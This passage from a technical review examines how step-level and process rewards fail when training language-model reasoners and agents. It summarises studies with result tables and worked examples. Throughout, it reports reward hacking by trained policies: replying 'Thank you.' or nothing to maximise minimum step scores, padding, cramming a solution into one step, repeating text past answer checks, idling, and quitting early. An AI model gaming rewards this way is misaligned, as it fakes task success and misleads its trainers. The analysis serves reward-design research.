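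A wrong solution from one of their runs shows how the two rules differ. The task was to rotate a complex number around a point. The solution had three steps of preparation and six of calculation, some of them wrong, and wrong steps scored below zero. Summation gave the three preparatory steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave every calculation step a negative credit. The first four steps' scores totaled 3.61, so the policy would have received more reward by stopping there than by continuing. The minimum-based rule (at T = 1 in this illustration) gave all nine steps a negative credit and gave the first wrong step the lowest.

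The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. Each model was trained separately with three kinds of reward: checked answers only, PRM scores only, or PRM scores for all problems plus checked answers for a tenth of them. The PRM was trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks.

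| Model | Before training | Checked answers | PRM, minimum | PRM, minimum, and a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training collapsed at step 25 when the sum replaced the minimum, whether or not the policy also had some checked answers. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, compared with 39.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Runs that used the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. This comparison is the best evidence that summation caused the collapse, because Cheng and colleagues changed the credit rule and kept the same PRM. It also shows that human step labels don't prevent the problem.

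The policies trained with summed step scores learned to write long preparations without solving the problem. When asked for the value of a sum of three trigonometric terms, one policy wrote seven steps of advice on which identities to apply but never substituted any numbers.

Runs with PRM scores reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps that runs with checked answers needed. But the accuracy figures in the table come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show any later collapse. The largest lead over checked answers alone was 5.0 points on average, when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on PRM scores plus a tenth of the checked answers. AMC23, a small set of competition problems, accounted for 4.5 of those points, with accuracy rising from 60.0% to 82.5%.

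### From too many steps to too few

Adding a step can lower the minimum step score but can't raise it. Suppose each real step has a 5% chance of a low score, because it contains an error or the PRM scores it wrongly. A solution with one step avoids low scores 95% of the time, one with ten steps 60%, and one with twenty steps 36%. If the PRM is the only source of reward, the safest solution is a single harmless sentence.

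In every experiment that used only scores from a process reward model (PRM), Cheng and colleagues found that the policy learned to exploit those scores. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the PRM reward began to climb at training step 270 while accuracy fell sharply. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The PRM scores each step from the question and the text so far, so it can't detect when a harmless opening is the whole response.

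Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) tested this independently in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They ran PURE's published code on the same three models, three times for each combination of model and reward. They used two PRMs, one trained on the human labels in PRM800K and the other trained without labels, using the probabilities that a language model assigned to a step being right or wrong.

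With the PRM trained on human labels, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed around iteration 30 into replies that were empty or contained only line breaks. With the unsupervised PRM, it began writing only one step at about iteration 100. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly set out the two cases and stopped. But the two Math models trained with the unsupervised PRM to the end of the run without any sign of reward hacking, and the smaller one's average accuracy was about 4 points higher than with checked answers. So the minimum creates an incentive to write little, but a policy doesn't always learn to exploit it within a run.

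The labels influenced which exploit the policy found. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM with ordinary supervision, using step labels from the unsupervised PRM. With this PRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote complete solutions as one long step instead of giving empty replies, so each solution received only one score.

Rewarding checked answers discourages empty replies, but checking only a tenth of the problems gives limited protection. If a right answer earns 1 on those problems, a policy that never answers loses at most 0.1 per problem on average. An empty reply still earns more if it raises the lowest step score by more than that. Mixing step scores with checked answers kept training stable in the main experiments by Cheng and colleagues. But in the reruns by Gadetsky and colleagues, at least one run ended in reward hacking for at least three of the six combinations of model and PRM.

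Other parts of the training method can also lead a policy to write long solutions as a single step. Cheng and colleagues saw this when they subtracted the average step score of the other attempts from every step. A ten-step solution then lost this amount ten times, while a one-step solution lost it only once, so the policy stopped writing the blank lines that separated its steps. They avoided this by instead subtracting a baseline for each token, scaled by the maximum length of a solution.

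In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) saw both kinds of failure with the same policy model. One of their rewards gave 40% of the weight to the share of steps that the PRM marked correct and 60% to its verdict on the whole solution. Splitting correct steps raises this share, though it can't exceed 1. If one step in five is wrong, the share is 0.80, and splitting the four correct steps into sixteen raises it to 0.94. For one problem, the policy's solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270, with simple additions spread over several lines. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four they compared.

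Another of their rewards divided each step's score by the number of steps in the solution, then compared individual steps across all attempts. A correct step earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution, so the policy put its whole solution into one step.

Useless text can return even when training uses the minimum step score. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores on Qwen2.5-7B and kept the checked answers, training went well until step 360. Then the policy produced some long, highly repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The answer check passed them, which rewarded every repeated line as well, and training collapsed within five updates. Counting such solutions as wrong hardly helped, because the policy began to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed. The PRM could have given the repeated steps low scores,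 but its training data contained no examples of repetition, and a repeated step that scores well does not lower the minimum.

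## How do progress metrics mislead agents that act over many turns?

Agents can pad their episodes too. A household agent can look around the room again, and a shopping agent can run another search, much as a reasoning model writes "Step done." Fan and colleagues saw both problems in a study that also reports some of the largest gains from step scores. The good and bad results differed mainly in where the scores came from and what the trainer compared them with.

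### One question for every step

For each step, their scorer returns a probability p that the step made progress. The trainer compares this score with those of all the other steps in the eight attempts at the same task:

credit of a step = (p − mean p of the group) / standard deviation of p in the group

advantage of a step = GRPO advantage + w · credit

If the standard deviation is below 0.1, the trainer uses 0.1 instead, so that tiny differences between scores don't become large credits. The weight w was 1 on ALFWorld.

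Steps receive credit even when every attempt in a group fails, as happened in most first-round groups (9 of 16 on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop). Across the nine ALFWorld groups without a success, steps in which the agent went somewhere new or opened or handled an object made up 21% of all steps, but 93% of the tenth with the highest credit.

The table shows success rates (%) after 150 rounds of training.

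| Test | GRPO | GRPO with step credit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | 66.3 | 90.0 | 23.7 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.7 | 92.9 | 29.2 |
| WebShop | 59.1 | 72.2 | 13.1 |

The ALFWorld figures are means over three training runs per method, and the 95% interval for the gain in seen rooms is 17.3 to 30.3 points. Agents trained with GRPO alone spent 43% of their steps returning to places they had already visited and 14% going to new ones. Agents trained with the step credit spent 24% of their steps returning to old places and 38% going to new ones.

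The step credit had a smaller lead over stronger methods. GiGPO, which derives a step-level signal from outcomes by comparing attempts that pass through the same state, reached 86.3% in seen rooms. It solved 63% of those episodes within ten steps, against 53% for the step credit. The step credit overtook GiGPO only when more steps were allowed, perhaps because scores that favour unexplored places produce a thorough search more reliably than a quick one.

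### Paying for any action with an effect

As a control, Fan and colleagues replaced the scorer with a simple rule. A step scored 0 if it was invalid, had no effect, or repeated an earlier action with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The rule seems to target the right mistakes, since untrained agents waste many turns on them.

After 60 rounds, the agent trained with the rule succeeded in 11.4% of episodes in seen rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone, 72.1% for GRPO with the model's scores, and 7.6% for the untrained agent. The rule did reduce actions without effect, and within eight updates it had done so faster than the model's scores. But the agent increasingly looked around, checked its inventory and examined objects. These actions count as having an effect because they return a description, but they don't advance the task.

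The size of the incentive depends on the mix of actions before training. In the first round of one run, about 38% of steps were invalid or had no effect. Leaving repeats aside, the rule scores the other 62% as 1. Standardisation turns that score into a credit of about +0.79 and gives the invalid or ineffective steps −1.27. Examining a lamp gets the same credit as picking up the cup the task requires, and is much easier because the agent must first find the cup. The decision model gave looking and examining an average score of 0.09, below the overall mean of 0.15, and gave taking an object 0.37. In training with its scores, idle actions fell from 23% of steps to 3%.

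The trainer credits each step only with its own score, so the idle actions, unlike padding in reasoning models, did not raise a summed reward. The rule does harm by making idle actions more likely at every turn, which uses up the fifty turns of an episode. In a group without successes, the outcome reward does not counteract this. The rule's success rate was higher than GRPO's at round ten but then fell below it.

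### Why the agent stopped buying

On WebShop, the model's own scores misled the agent. To succeed, an agent has to open a suitable product, select the requested options, such as size and colour, and buy it. An untrained agent can search reasonably well but usually buys the wrong thing, so a competent judge will give most of its purchases low scores.

The table shows average scores in the first round, before any update. The last column shows these scores minus 0.20, the average over all steps, without dividing by the standard deviation.

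| Action | Average score | Difference from all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Going back to the search page | 0.47 | +0.27 |
| Searching | 0.46 | +0.26 |
| Opening a product | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Turning a page | 0.24 | +0.04 |
| Selecting an option, with an effect | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Buying | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Action without effect | 0.06 | −0.14 |

An agent on a product page can buy the product or go back to searching. On average, going back scores 0.39 more, so training makes the agent leave without buying. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 episodes within three rounds. An episode can't succeed without a purchase, so the drop also leaves fewer successes from which the outcome reward could teach the agent to buy.

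This can happen even when every individual score is correct. Buying scored badly because the agent was not yet good at it, and the update then made the agent less likely to buy. Since each step receives only its own score, a search also isn't penalized when it leads to nothing useful.

Fan and colleagues corrected the problem by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind:

credit of a step = (p − mean p of steps of its kind in the group) / standard deviation of p in the group

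A step's kind combines the type of page with the type of action, such as buying from a product page. Suppose a search scores 0.50, a wrong purchase 0.03 and a right purchase 0.90, and the group's averages match those in the table. Before the division, comparing each step with all steps gives +0.30, −0.17 and +0.70. Comparing each step only with others of its kind gives +0.04, −0.05 and +0.82. A wrong purchase still scores slightly below an ordinary search, and a right purchase scores far above both.

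Subtracting a single average from every step's reward is an ordinary baseline and doesn't change the expected update. Subtracting a separate average for each kind of action does change it, because the baseline then depends on what the agent does. Within a group, the credits for each kind of action add up to zero, so the agent can still learn from them which product to buy, but they no longer favour searching over buying as such. The agent has to learn that choice from the outcome reward.

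If the correction put useless clicks in a group of their own, the trainer would compare them only with each other, and on average they would receive no penalty. Fan and colleagues therefore group each useless click with the most frequent real action on its page or, on a product page, with selecting an option. The method also needs several examples of each action, because a purchase that is alone in its group equals the group average and gets zero credit, however good it was.

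Even with the new comparison, giving the step credit a weight of 1 made it dominate the update, and the agent learned to buy late. The main WebShop runs used a weight of 0.3. In the final test, the agents bought a product other than the intended one in 12.5% of episodes, compared with 25.7% under GRPO alone. They ended without buying anything in 7.2% of episodes, compared with 4.7% under GRPO alone.

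The averages in the table come from 1,643 steps by an untrained agent, so they can show the problem before it affects training. The test is whether the actions needed to complete a task score above the average of all steps. On ALFWorld they did. The mean was 0.15, while using a lamp averaged 0.45, taking or placing an object 0.37, and heating, cooling or cleaning one 0.35. On WebShop, selecting options and buying scored below the mean. But Fan and colleagues chose the WebShop comparison after short pilot runs, so the test fits two cases they already knew about and has not yet been shown to predict a new one.

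There are other reasons for caution. The study is a November 2026 preprint that tests one policy of 1.5 billion parameters on two benchmarks. The comparison with the rule uses a single run per method, stopped at round 60 of 150. In WebShop, 91% of the test goals also occurred in training. On a separate split with unseen goals, the gain over GRPO was 7.8 points (77.0% against 69.2%), again from single runs.

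The scorer is a closed commercial model, and Fan and colleagues don't know what data it was trained on. Its input includes whether the episode succeeded. In the first 25 rounds of an ALFWorld run, the outcome explained only 7% of the variation in its scores, and the kind of step explained 39%. So the scores did not simply repeat the outcome, but the results don't show how well the model would judge steps if the outcome were left out of its input.

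### Holding a subgoal and reaching it

Many agent tasks have subgoals that a program can check, which seems to avoid the difficulties of a learned judge, but the designer still has to decide when a subgoal earns its reward. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to decide this on tasks in which an agent works through a series of images. Each image disappears from the agent's prompt when it moves to the next, so the agent has to store the information it will need later and where it came from. A program checks each subgoal and the earlier subgoals on which it depends, and progress is the share of subgoals that currently pass.

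A progress metric can be used to reward the agent at every step for its current progress, or only for the change in progress. Suppose the agent has at most ten steps to complete a task with five equally weighted subgoals, the last of which is the final answer.

| Behaviour | Current progress paid at every step | Change in progress paid |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches four subgoals in four steps, then idles until step 10 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
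| Reaches a subgoal every second step and answers at step 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Reaches four subgoals in four steps and answers at step 5, ending the episode | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The idle agent collects 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 on the way and then another 0.8 at each of the six remaining steps. If answering ends the episode, the agent that works quickest and finishes earns the least. Chen, Qin and colleagues prove more generally that when the final answer carries less than half of the total weight and the episode is long enough, some attempts that stop short of answering earn more than a steady, successful one.

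As in potential-based shaping, the agent's reward also drops when it loses a subgoal. ViStep-RL subtracts as much as it gave for reaching the subgoal, and also removes the credit for any subgoals that depended on it. It deliberately leaves the progress at the end of the episode in the return, because that progress includes the final answer and serves as the task's reward. Each mistake, such as a failed tool call, reduces the reward by a further 1/n in a task with n subgoals.

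Crediting each action separately, as ViStep-RL does, prevents extra steps from adding to earlier steps' rewards, but it wouldn't fix the fault in the first version, which would still reward an idle step. If progress is at 0.8, an idle step would receive 0.8 under the first version and nothing under the second.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, and required both the right answer and valid evidence for every subgoal. The figures are success rates (%).

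| Progress reward | 500 test tasks | 200 further tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Current progress at every step | 22.6 | 12.0 |
| None, only the charge for mistakes | 23.8 | 12.5 |
| Change in progress | 25.8 | 15.5 |

Rewarding the change in progress beat rewarding the current level by 3.2 points on the larger set, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.6. Rewarding the current level also did worse than using no progress reward, but only by six tasks in 500 and one in 200. On the larger set, the agent rewarded for changes completed more tasks than the agent trained without a progress reward, yet satisfied fewer subgoals (51.8% versus 54.1%). The experiment is good evidence against rewarding the current level of progress, but weaker evidence that subgoal rewards are worth using.

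### Going backwards for free

Distance to a goal is another natural measure of progress. In *TVWorld*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find pages in a television's menus by pressing keys on a remote control. They had recorded the menus as a graph, so a program could compute how each key press changed the distance to the target page. The standard reward was 1 for moving closer, 0.2 for staying at the same distance and 0 for moving away.

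Adding these rewards over an episode would repeat the mistake that sent Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle in circles. Suppose the target is three presses away and the agent has fifty presses. The direct route earns 3. If the agent first moves away and comes back, the retreat earns 0 and the return earns 1, so the longer route earns 4. With 23 such detours before the direct route, the agent uses 49 presses and earns 26. Pressing a key that does nothing also earns 0.2 each time.

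The actual training method compares rewards for single key presses instead of adding them up across presses. It takes one screen from a prepared route and has the policy propose eight responses, each with one key. The environment executes each key once, and GRPO compares the eight rewards. A key that leads closer always ranks above one that leads away. The agent can't recover the lost reward by returning on a later press, because that press belongs to a separate comparison. Looping away and back therefore earns nothing extra, even though the reward for each press is unchanged.

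Because each step is credited separately, the agent chooses only by the immediate change in distance, so there must always be a step that reduces the distance. Ma and colleagues mainly measured distance as the average number of random key presses needed to reach the target. From any other page, this number is one more than its average over the pages one press away, so at least one of those pages must be closer. An agent that always picks a key with a reward of 1 therefore can't get stuck or loop, and it will reach the target, though not necessarily by the shortest route. If an obstacle had made every route lead away from the target at some point, the same reward would have taught the agent to stop in front of the obstacle.

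The trained agent reached 68.3% of its targets on a different brand of television, compared with 48.0% after supervised training alone. Ma and colleagues also adjusted the reward for steps just after a mistake. For example, after a key press that did nothing, repeating it earned 0 and moving away earned 0.1. With this change, success rose from 64.0% to 67.2% on text instructions and from 67.6% to 68.8% on instructions given as a picture. But three runs with the adjusted reward ranged from 64.0% to 70.8% on text, so the improvement could be due to chance.

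### Subgoals against steps

A reward for subgoals alone leaves a slow route as good as a quick one. The phone maker vivo addressed this in a system that operates apps on real phones. Its *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (vivo AI Lab, 2026) gives half of the reward for subgoals and half for economy:

reward = 0.5 · (subgoals reached / subgoals necessary) + 0.5 · (subgoals necessary / steps taken)

A language model judges which subgoals a task needs and which ones an attempt reached. The economy term is there to stop the agent from reaching the goal through long detours, and among successful attempts it does favour the shorter one. But the numerator contains the subgoals that were necessary, whether or not the agent reached them. For a task with four subgoals, the printed formula gives these rewards:

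| Attempt | Subgoal term | Economy term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches all four in 8 steps | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Reaches all four in 20 steps | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Reaches two and stops after 4 steps | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Stops after 1 step, having reached none | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

An agent earns the most by giving up immediately. Capping the ratio of subgoals to steps at 1 would reduce that total to 0.50, but stopping halfway would still tie with finishing in eight steps and beat finishing in twenty. Paying the economy term only for completed tasks would remove the incentive to quit early, because every completed attempt would earn more than 0.50 and no incomplete one could earn more than 0.375.

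The report describes safeguards that may keep the agent from exploiting this. The trainer discards groups whose success rate is outside a useful range, so a group in which every attempt gives up early should not affect the policy. It can also bring back earlier successful attempts. The finished system completed 84.9% of the phone tasks in AndroidWorld, a public benchmark, but it had also gone through two earlier stages of training, so the result is weak evidence about this formula.

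vivo adds a second signal, for which the judge rates each action +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it led the task off course. The trainer standardises these ratings within each attempt and adds them to the GRPO advantage. The choice of comparison matters here as it did on WebShop. In an attempt with eight necessary actions and two useless ones, the useless actions get −2. If the other eight actions were harmful, the same two useless actions would get +2, and their step credit would make them more likely.

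In ViStep-RL, Chen, Qin and colleagues guard against this reversal by taking the direction of each update from the action's own reward and using the comparison with other actions only to set the update's size. An action that lost progress can't receive positive credit just because others did worse, and an action that changed nothing receives no credit.

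## When do step rewards block valid alternative routes?

On the five-place map, the designer's bonus of 0.5 for entering A raises the value of that route from 0.9 to 1.4, while the equally short route through C stays at 0.9. Unlike the loop through B, this fault causes no visibly bad behaviour. An agent that always goes through A still reaches the goal on time, so its success rate doesn't show that it has stopped using C.

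The bonus causes a problem once the routes differ. Suppose the move from A to G succeeds with probability p = 0.7 and otherwise ends the episode in failure. The route through A is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, while the route through C is still worth 0.9. With the bonus, going straight through A gives 0.5 + 0.63 = 1.13, so training still favours the worse route. It would do so unless p were below about 0.44, where 0.5 + 0.9p is less than 0.9.

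Potential-based shaping ranks the routes correctly again. With the same potential of 0.5 at A, the expected return through A is 0.45 + 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.63, the same as without shaping, because the agent loses the 0.5 on leaving A whether or not the move succeeds. But a trainer that credits each step only with its own score will still favour A, because only the move to A earns an immediate reward. To fix this, the designer could set the potentials to the true values, 0.7 for A and 1 for C, which would make the first rewards 0.63 and 0.9. That requires knowing that C leads to the goal, which the designer overlooked.

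### Moving away from the goal

In the mountain car problem, a standard test task that Andrew Moore introduced in his 1990 doctoral thesis, a car has to climb out of a valley to a goal at the top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is weaker than gravity on the slope, so it can't drive straight up to the goal, even at full throttle. It has to reverse up the left-hand hill first and use the speed it gains on the way down.

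The obvious progress metric is the reduction in horizontal distance to the goal, but it penalises every step the car takes backwards, even though the car must back up to reach the goal. These penalties cancel when the car comes back if the trainer adds up the scores without discounting. But if the trainer judges each step only by its own score, the car learns to push right and gets stuck partway up the hill.

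The metric fails because it ignores speed. A car moving fast through the bottom of the valley can be closer to success than one standing still on the right-hand slope. Mechanical energy, which combines height and speed, is a better measure. It rises when the engine pushes in the direction the car is already moving, so backing up the left-hand hill counts as progress. But a designer who thinks of using energy already understands how to solve the task.

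Walls create the same problem in a maze. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoided it by measuring distance along open paths. Their policy reads a 17-by-17 maze as text and writes out a complete route, which earns a single reward:

reward = ½ · (L* − d) / L* + ½ · L* / L

Here L* is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, d is the number of moves still needed to reach the goal from the route's last square, and L is the route's length. The second term applies only if the route reaches the goal, and neither term can fall below zero. A route that runs into a wall gets 0.

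Suppose the shortest path through a maze takes 40 moves, but the goal is only 28 squares from the start if we ignore the walls. One attempt ends in a dead end 2 squares from the goal, but still 30 moves away because of the walls. Another stops halfway along the shortest path, 20 squares and 20 moves from the goal.

| Where the attempt ends | Distance covered, ignoring walls | Distance covered, along open paths |
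|---|---|---|
| Dead end beside the goal | 93% | 25% |
| Halfway along the correct route | 29% | 50% |

A reward that ignored the walls would strongly favour the dead end. Ramasubramanian and colleagues did not train a policy with such a reward, so the example shows the incentive but does not measure any loss in performance. Their own reward depends only on where a route ends and how long it is, so it treats all shortest routes alike and does not penalize individual moves away from the goal.

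Computing path distance requires a complete map, which a designer seldom has for a website or a mathematical proof. Path distance also ignores the risk that a move will fail. On the five-place map, A and C both count as one move from G, even if the move from A fails 30% of the time.

### Matching one recorded route

Designers of agents for websites and phones often have no map, but they have recordings of people completing tasks. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes the usual way to score an agent against such a recording. At each step, the model sees the recorded history and predicts an action. A program compares the prediction with what the person did, then moves to the next recorded step.

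The same comparison can serve as a training reward, but then a valid action that the person did not take counts as a failure. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, call this *partial verifiability*, because a match confirms that an action is good but a mismatch does not show that it is bad. Suppose that opening a menu and using the search box work equally well, and the policy chooses each half the time. If the recording shows the menu and GRPO compares eight proposals, four of each, each menu proposal gets an advantage of +1 and each search proposal gets −1.

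More recordings do not necessarily solve this. If 60% of people use the menu and 40% use the search box, a model trained to imitate them learns to use both in those proportions. Suppose the model is instead rewarded for matching one recording at a time. Using the same mixture, it would match 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but if it always used the menu, it would match 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours dropping the search box.

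Yang and colleagues limit the damage by keeping the policy close to a reference model. If the trainer subtracts β times the divergence from the reference model, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

probability under the reference model · exp(reward / β)

Suppose the reference model uses the menu and the search box equally often, and their unstandardised rewards are 1 and 0. The search box keeps a probability of 27% with β = 1, but less than 0.01% with β = 0.1. Yang and colleagues also reduce the weight of negative updates, since these may penalise valid actions. They report that the penalty for drifting from the reference model makes offline scores better predictors of success in live use. Neither measure identifies which mismatched actions were valid, and a strong penalty also makes the model slower to learn better actions.

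A small rate of false mismatches has a large effect on long tasks. If an agent always acts correctly but chooses a valid alternative to the recorded action one time in ten, it reproduces a ten-step recording in only 35% of attempts. *BacktrackAgent* (2025) gives three short examples of attempts that visited the essential pages and completed the required operations, yet none matched its recording on both the position and the text of every action. These worked examples do not show how often this happens.

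*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes an agent's success rate at reproducing a recording as a lower bound on its real success rate. It cites a 2024 agent whose success rate rose from 12% to 36% when its developers evaluated it online. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) similarly reports that agents often score higher when humans judge them than when their steps are compared with a reference path, because a single path leaves out exploratory steps and other solutions.

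We can't tell from such gaps how many valid actions the comparison rejected. As *UItron* (2025) points out, an agent in a live environment can explore and recover from a mistake, while in offline evaluation one mismatched step fails the whole task. Some of the rise from 12% to 36% may come from mistakes that the agent later repaired. Someone would have to judge each mismatched action to separate these mistakes from valid alternatives.

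*OpenCUA* (2025), which presents open models and data for computer-use agents, lists several valid actions in advance for each step of its offline benchmark. Agents with higher step scores on this benchmark clearly tended to succeed more often on a live benchmark with a limit of 15 steps. This is good evidence that step accuracy can be informative, though it does not show how much the additional actions contributed. A score that ranks finished agents well may still penalise a valid action whenever it occurs in training.

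Another finding suggests that departures from the usual route often signal trouble. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same model on the same task, measuring how closely the tools used in each run overlap with a consensus set for the task. Overlap is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. An increase of 0.060 in overlap was associated with a success rate 5.3 percentage points higher. The paper presents this as a causal effect, but it also proposes a cleaner test: copying a run at the point where it drifts and steering only one copy back towards the usual tools.

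This result supports watching for unusual tool use but not penalising every instance, because a departure can be a bad sign on average and still be correct in a particular run. The measure is also weakest where the routes differ most. If a task can be solved through either a web search or a direct database connection, the consensus set contains only the few tools that both routes use.

### New methods, exploration and corrected mistakes

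A scorer can reject a valid route even without a recording to compare the route with. Suppose a policy counts the four-person committees in an unusual way, grouping them by their highest-numbered member, and this step raises the policy's chance of success from 0.40 to 0.60. If the prover also starts at 0.40 but its chance of success falls to 0.10 after the step, the step gets a progress score of −0.30. The score is negative because the prover rarely finishes this method correctly, yet training on it makes the policy less likely to use the method.

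Scorers reject correct steps fairly often. The PRM from *Save the Good Prefix* rejected correct steps in a quarter of the wrong solutions in its test, though the results do not show whether those steps were unfamiliar or just hard to judge.

Corrected mistakes are a different problem because the original step is wrong. In the committee solution from earlier, the policy gets a product wrong in step 4 and corrects it in step 5. Under the minimum-based credit of Cheng and colleagues, every step up to and including the mistake would receive the mistake's low score, even though the solution ends correctly. *Save the Good Prefix* avoids this for successful attempts because its PRM scores only failed ones. In a failed attempt, however, steps after the first mistake earn no credit, even if the policy corrects the mistake and makes useful progress.

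Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to train a scorer that recognises repairs. They took the single-step labels in PRM800K and added examples that merge two neighbouring steps:

| First step | Second step | Label for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Positive | Neutral or negative | Negative |
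| Neutral or negative | Positive | Positive |
| Neutral or negative | Neutral or negative | Negative |

The pair always takes the label of its second step, with neutral counted as negative, so a mistake followed by its correction becomes a positive example. But the rule does not require the second step to repair the first, so any good step after a bad or neutral one also makes the pair positive. The rule also penalizes exploration, since a neutral step after a sound one makes the pair negative. Wang and colleagues say they deliberately label consecutive neutral steps as negative to discourage reasoning that makes no progress.

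They tested the resulting hierarchical reward model (HRM) by having a fixed 72-billion-parameter policy propose N candidates for each next step and keeping the highest-scoring one. The outcome reward model instead chose among N complete solutions. The table shows accuracy (%) with scorers trained on human labels.

| Scorer | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 62.2 | 67.7 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 63.3 |
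| PRM | 70.0 | 64.4 | 61.1 | 58.8 | 57.7 |
| HRM | 72.2 | 71.1 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

As the search offered more candidates, accuracy fell with the ordinary PRM but rose with the HRM. The fall is what one would expect if more candidates give the PRM more chances to pick a step it overrates. But the test probably contained only 90 problems, since every figure in the table is a rounded multiple of 1/90.

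The contrast was smaller when both scorers learned from automatic labels and Wang and colleagues tested them on other problem sets. On MATH500, increasing the number of candidates from two to 512 raised accuracy from 46.8% to 68.8% with the PRM and from 49.0% to 73.6% with the HRM. On the easier problems of GSM8K, the two were nearly equal with 512 candidates, at 91.8% and 92.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gap to GSM8K's short solutions, which leave little room for mistakes and repairs.

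These results are consistent with the idea that ordinary PRMs undervalue corrected reasoning, but they do not establish it. Wang and colleagues did not report separate results for solutions with a corrected mistake. The HRM also had about 30% more training examples in the experiments with automatic labels. Finally, they used the scorers only to guide a search, so they did not test whether a policy trained with the HRM would correct itself more often.

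### Accepting several routes

One remedy is to write down a set of acceptable paths. Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025), in *CORE*, represent each task as a finite automaton, a diagram of states and the tool calls that lead from one to another. A call may change the state, leave it as it is, or have no arrow in the diagram, in which case CORE records it as harmful. CORE then removes calls that changed nothing and compares the rest with each path in a list of ideal ones. For an agent's path of m calls and an ideal path of n calls, the score is

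path correctness = 1 − 2d / (m + n + d)

where d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one path into the other. The agent gets its best score against any listed path. On the five-place map, with each move treated as a call, the scores depend heavily on whether the designer remembered C:

| Route | Only the route through A listed | Both routes listed |
|---|---|---|
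| S, A, G | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| S, C, G | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| S, A, B, A, G | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the designer forgets C, that route scores lower than the useless loop through B. If the automaton also lacks the moves to and from C, CORE counts both as harmful. The method therefore accepts only the routes its designers foresee, and Michelakis and colleagues had to supply a manually verified automaton for every prompt. *Beyond the Final Answer* calls annotating all valid trajectories "prohibitively expensive" and proposes judging each step against the evidence an agent has gathered so far, without a reference path.

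Programs can help list the valid routes. For *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025), people identified which tools depend on the results of others, and an algorithm generated every order that respects those dependencies. One task, making a presentation about a popular film, needs four tools and has five acceptable paths. The number grows quickly, since five independent actions can be ordered in 120 ways. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, merges several human recordings into a graph wherever they reach the same screen. If two recordings share a screen in the middle, an agent can follow the first half of one and the second half of the other. The graph still doesn't include actions that nobody recorded.

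If subgoals can be reached in any order, the designer doesn't have to list the valid orders. AgentBoard, an evaluation suite from 2024, measured progress through annotated subgoals and, according to *DetourBench* (2026), could accept several routes. The designer still has to choose subgoals that every valid route passes through. A subgoal such as "Visit A" would bring back the original fault, and on the five-place map, the only place both routes share after the start is G. The more the valid routes differ, the fewer subgoals they share, so a metric that is fair to all of them may give little feedback along the way.

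Another option is to score the state an agent reaches and ignore the action that led there. In *A3* (2025), a test for Android agents, a language model looks for a list of essential states in a sliding window over the episode. Two agents that reach the same screen by different taps then get the same credit. Checking states exactly usually requires a working copy of the environment. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) replaces the copy with language models that simulate the tools and infer the resulting state. Its judgements agreed with human ones in more than 90% of cases, which may be enough for comparing agents but could leave many errors for a policy to exploit during training.

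Scoring only the state can also accept routes that should not count as valid. Michelakis and colleagues describe an agent that had to check whether a rule was part of a company's terms of service before enforcing it. The agent enforced the rule without checking, and the final state happened to be right. In their simulated legal compliance tasks, agents reached the correct final state every time but had an average path correctness of only 0.41. Part of that difference may come from valid paths missing from the automata. But required checks and bans on dangerous actions are part of the task, and a designer can write them as explicit constraints while leaving the agent free to choose any route that satisfies them.

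### Do step rewards reduce variety?

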